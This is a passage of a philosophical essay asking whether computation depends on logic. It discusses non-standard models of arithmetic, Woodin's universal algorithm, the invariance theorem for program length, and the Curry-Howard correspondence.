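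c cannot be 0, 1, 2 or any other ordinary number, because for each of these we can prove from PA that the machine is still running. So c is larger than all of them. If we count down from c to c − 1, c − 2 and so on, we never reach 0. Logicians call such numbers non-standard. By every test we can express in the language of PA, c is an ordinary finite number.

W. Hugh Woodin found a more surprising program, which Hamkins (2022) describes in *Every Countable Model of Arithmetic or Set Theory Has a Pointwise-Definable End Extension*. We can prove from PA that it prints only finitely many numbers. It prints none when run for any ordinary number of steps. But for any finite list, such as 4, 8, 15, there is a model of PA in which the program prints exactly that list. In a longer model, which adds new numbers after all the old ones, it can print any continuation of the list.

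In *The Modal Logic of Arithmetic Potentialism and the Universal Algorithm* (2018), Hamkins concludes that a single program can compute any function on the whole numbers if we run it in the right model of arithmetic. This includes the function that determines which programs halt. Turing's theorem still holds because the program prints these answers only after a non-standard number of steps, so nobody would see one after any ordinary length of time.

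Classical logic holds in all these models, and none of them contains a true contradiction. So two models can both satisfy classical logic and all the axioms of PA and still differ on whether a machine halts. Computation also needs the distinction between finite and infinite.

Yudkowsky's dialogue *Second-Order Logic* considers how we might secure that distinction. Second-order logic rules out non-standard numbers because it lets us talk about all properties of numbers, including those that the language of PA cannot express. But a critic can ask what "all properties" means, since we can also read the same sentences as being about a smaller collection of properties. One speaker then appeals to physics. He expects never to see the machine halt, however long he watches, and concludes that time in our universe has only standard moments. The other answers that time might end, in which case we would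 not need a theory of endless time.

The appeal to physics makes "finite" depend on the structure of time in our universe. Suppose that in another universe time continued through non-standard moments, and the machine searching for a proof of 0 = 1 halted at one of them. People there might announce that they had found a proof. But by our count the "proof" could have infinitely many lines, so nobody could get from the first line to the last in finitely many steps. They would be using the word "finite" differently, and our arithmetic would be as consistent as before.

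### Program length and the choice of machine

One well-known theorem may seem to show that computation does not depend on a framework at all. Write K_U(x) for the length of the shortest program that makes a universal machine U print the string x. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

The proof uses a compiler, a fixed set of instructions that makes U imitate V. Such a compiler exists because U is universal, and c is its length. If we put the compiler in front of V's shortest program for x, U will print x, so U's shortest program for x is at most c longer than V's. If the compiler takes 2,000 bits and V needs a million bits to print the history of some universe, U needs at most 1,002,000. The same argument works in the other direction, usually with a different constant.

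Schmidhuber uses the theorem to argue that it does not matter which machine the Great Programmer owns. This is right for most purposes, but the constant can be large. For any universe we choose, we can design a machine that prints that universe's whole history when we type a single 0. In a later paper, *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber also shows that the kind of machine matters, because machines that can correct what they have printed have much shorter programs for certain strings than machines that cannot.

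The theorem does not show that program length is independent of logic, because we describe U, V and the compiler in the same logic. The proof assumes that V prints x and does not also fail to print it, and that there is a shortest program that prints x. In classical logic there must be one, because every nonempty set of whole numbers has a smallest member. An intuitionist cannot use that principle here, because to identify the shortest program she would have to know which shorter ones never print x, which is a halting problem. She can still prove that for every V program that prints x, there is a U program at most c longer that also prints x.

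Extending the theorem to different logics would require a compiler from one logic to another. In a sense such compilers exist, since an ordinary computer can print every theorem of LP. But printing "p and not-p" does not make it true, and this is what Meadows and Weber mean when they deny that imitating a theory is the same as sharing it.

### Whether computation or logic comes first

Computation and formal logic each seem to presuppose the other. A list of statements is a formal proof only if a clerk could check it by rote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the idea of a mechanical method in the Church-Turing thesis came from logic and mathematics. Church and Turing needed to define such a method exactly because Hilbert had asked whether one could settle every question in formal logic. In turn, we use logic to prove anything general about what machines can do.

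A computer can generate all of formal logic, but this does not show that computation is more basic, because logic can also represent every computation. Schmidhuber notes that one program can list every theorem that follows from every possible set of axioms, so in a sense his universes include Tegmark's. He adds that we can express every computation as a statement of number theory, so the inclusion also runs the other way. Structures, formal systems and computations can each represent the others, and Tegmark draws them as the corners of a triangle with a question mark in the middle.

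Wadler gives the best case that logic holds in every universe. Haskell Curry and William Howard discovered a correspondence in which statements match types of data and proofs match programs. For example, the proof that "A and B" follows from "B and A" matches a program that takes a pair of items and swaps them. Simplifying the proof matches running the program. Wadler can easily imagine a universe with different gravity but finds it difficult to conceive of one where the fundamental rules of logic fail. He concludes that lambda calculus, which matches those rules, would hold in other universes too.

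This is another argument from what we can conceive, and it has the same weakness as the others. The correspondence also holds for too many logics to show which rules are fundamental. Howard described it for intuitionistic logic, and others have since extended it to classical, modal and linear logic, each with its own kind of program. It also doesn't cover all of computation. In the version of lambda calculus that matches a consistent logic, every program halts, and some computable functions have no program. If we add unrestricted recursion to get them back, a program that loops for ever can have any type, so it would count as a proof of any statement.

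Using computation to define "finite" is also circular. In 1959 Stanley Tennenbaum proved that no Turing machine can compute addition in a countable non-standard model of PA. We could therefore try to define the ordinary numbers as the ones a machine can add. But a machine can add only if it finishes after finitely many steps, so we would already need to understand "finite".

Neither computation nor formal logic has a good claim to be more basic, because both depend on our being able to tell marks apart, apply a simple rule to them, and stop. Wadler makes a similar point about Lewis Carroll's regress. He has to use "when" and "then" to explain the rules for "if", and answers that everyone already understands implication informally.

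That shared ability requires some consistency. Someone who checks a proof in LP has to determine whether each line fits a rule, and if a line could both fit and not fit, the check would settle nothing. Many non-classical logicians accept this and assume that classical logic is safe for strings of symbols. Meadows and Weber complain that this gives classical logic a privileged place, but the privilege is small, since it covers only the marks we use and not everything we describe with them. A computer also needs consistent marks, but it could work in a universe that contained an inconsistent object such as Sylvan's box, as long as its memory did not depend on that object.
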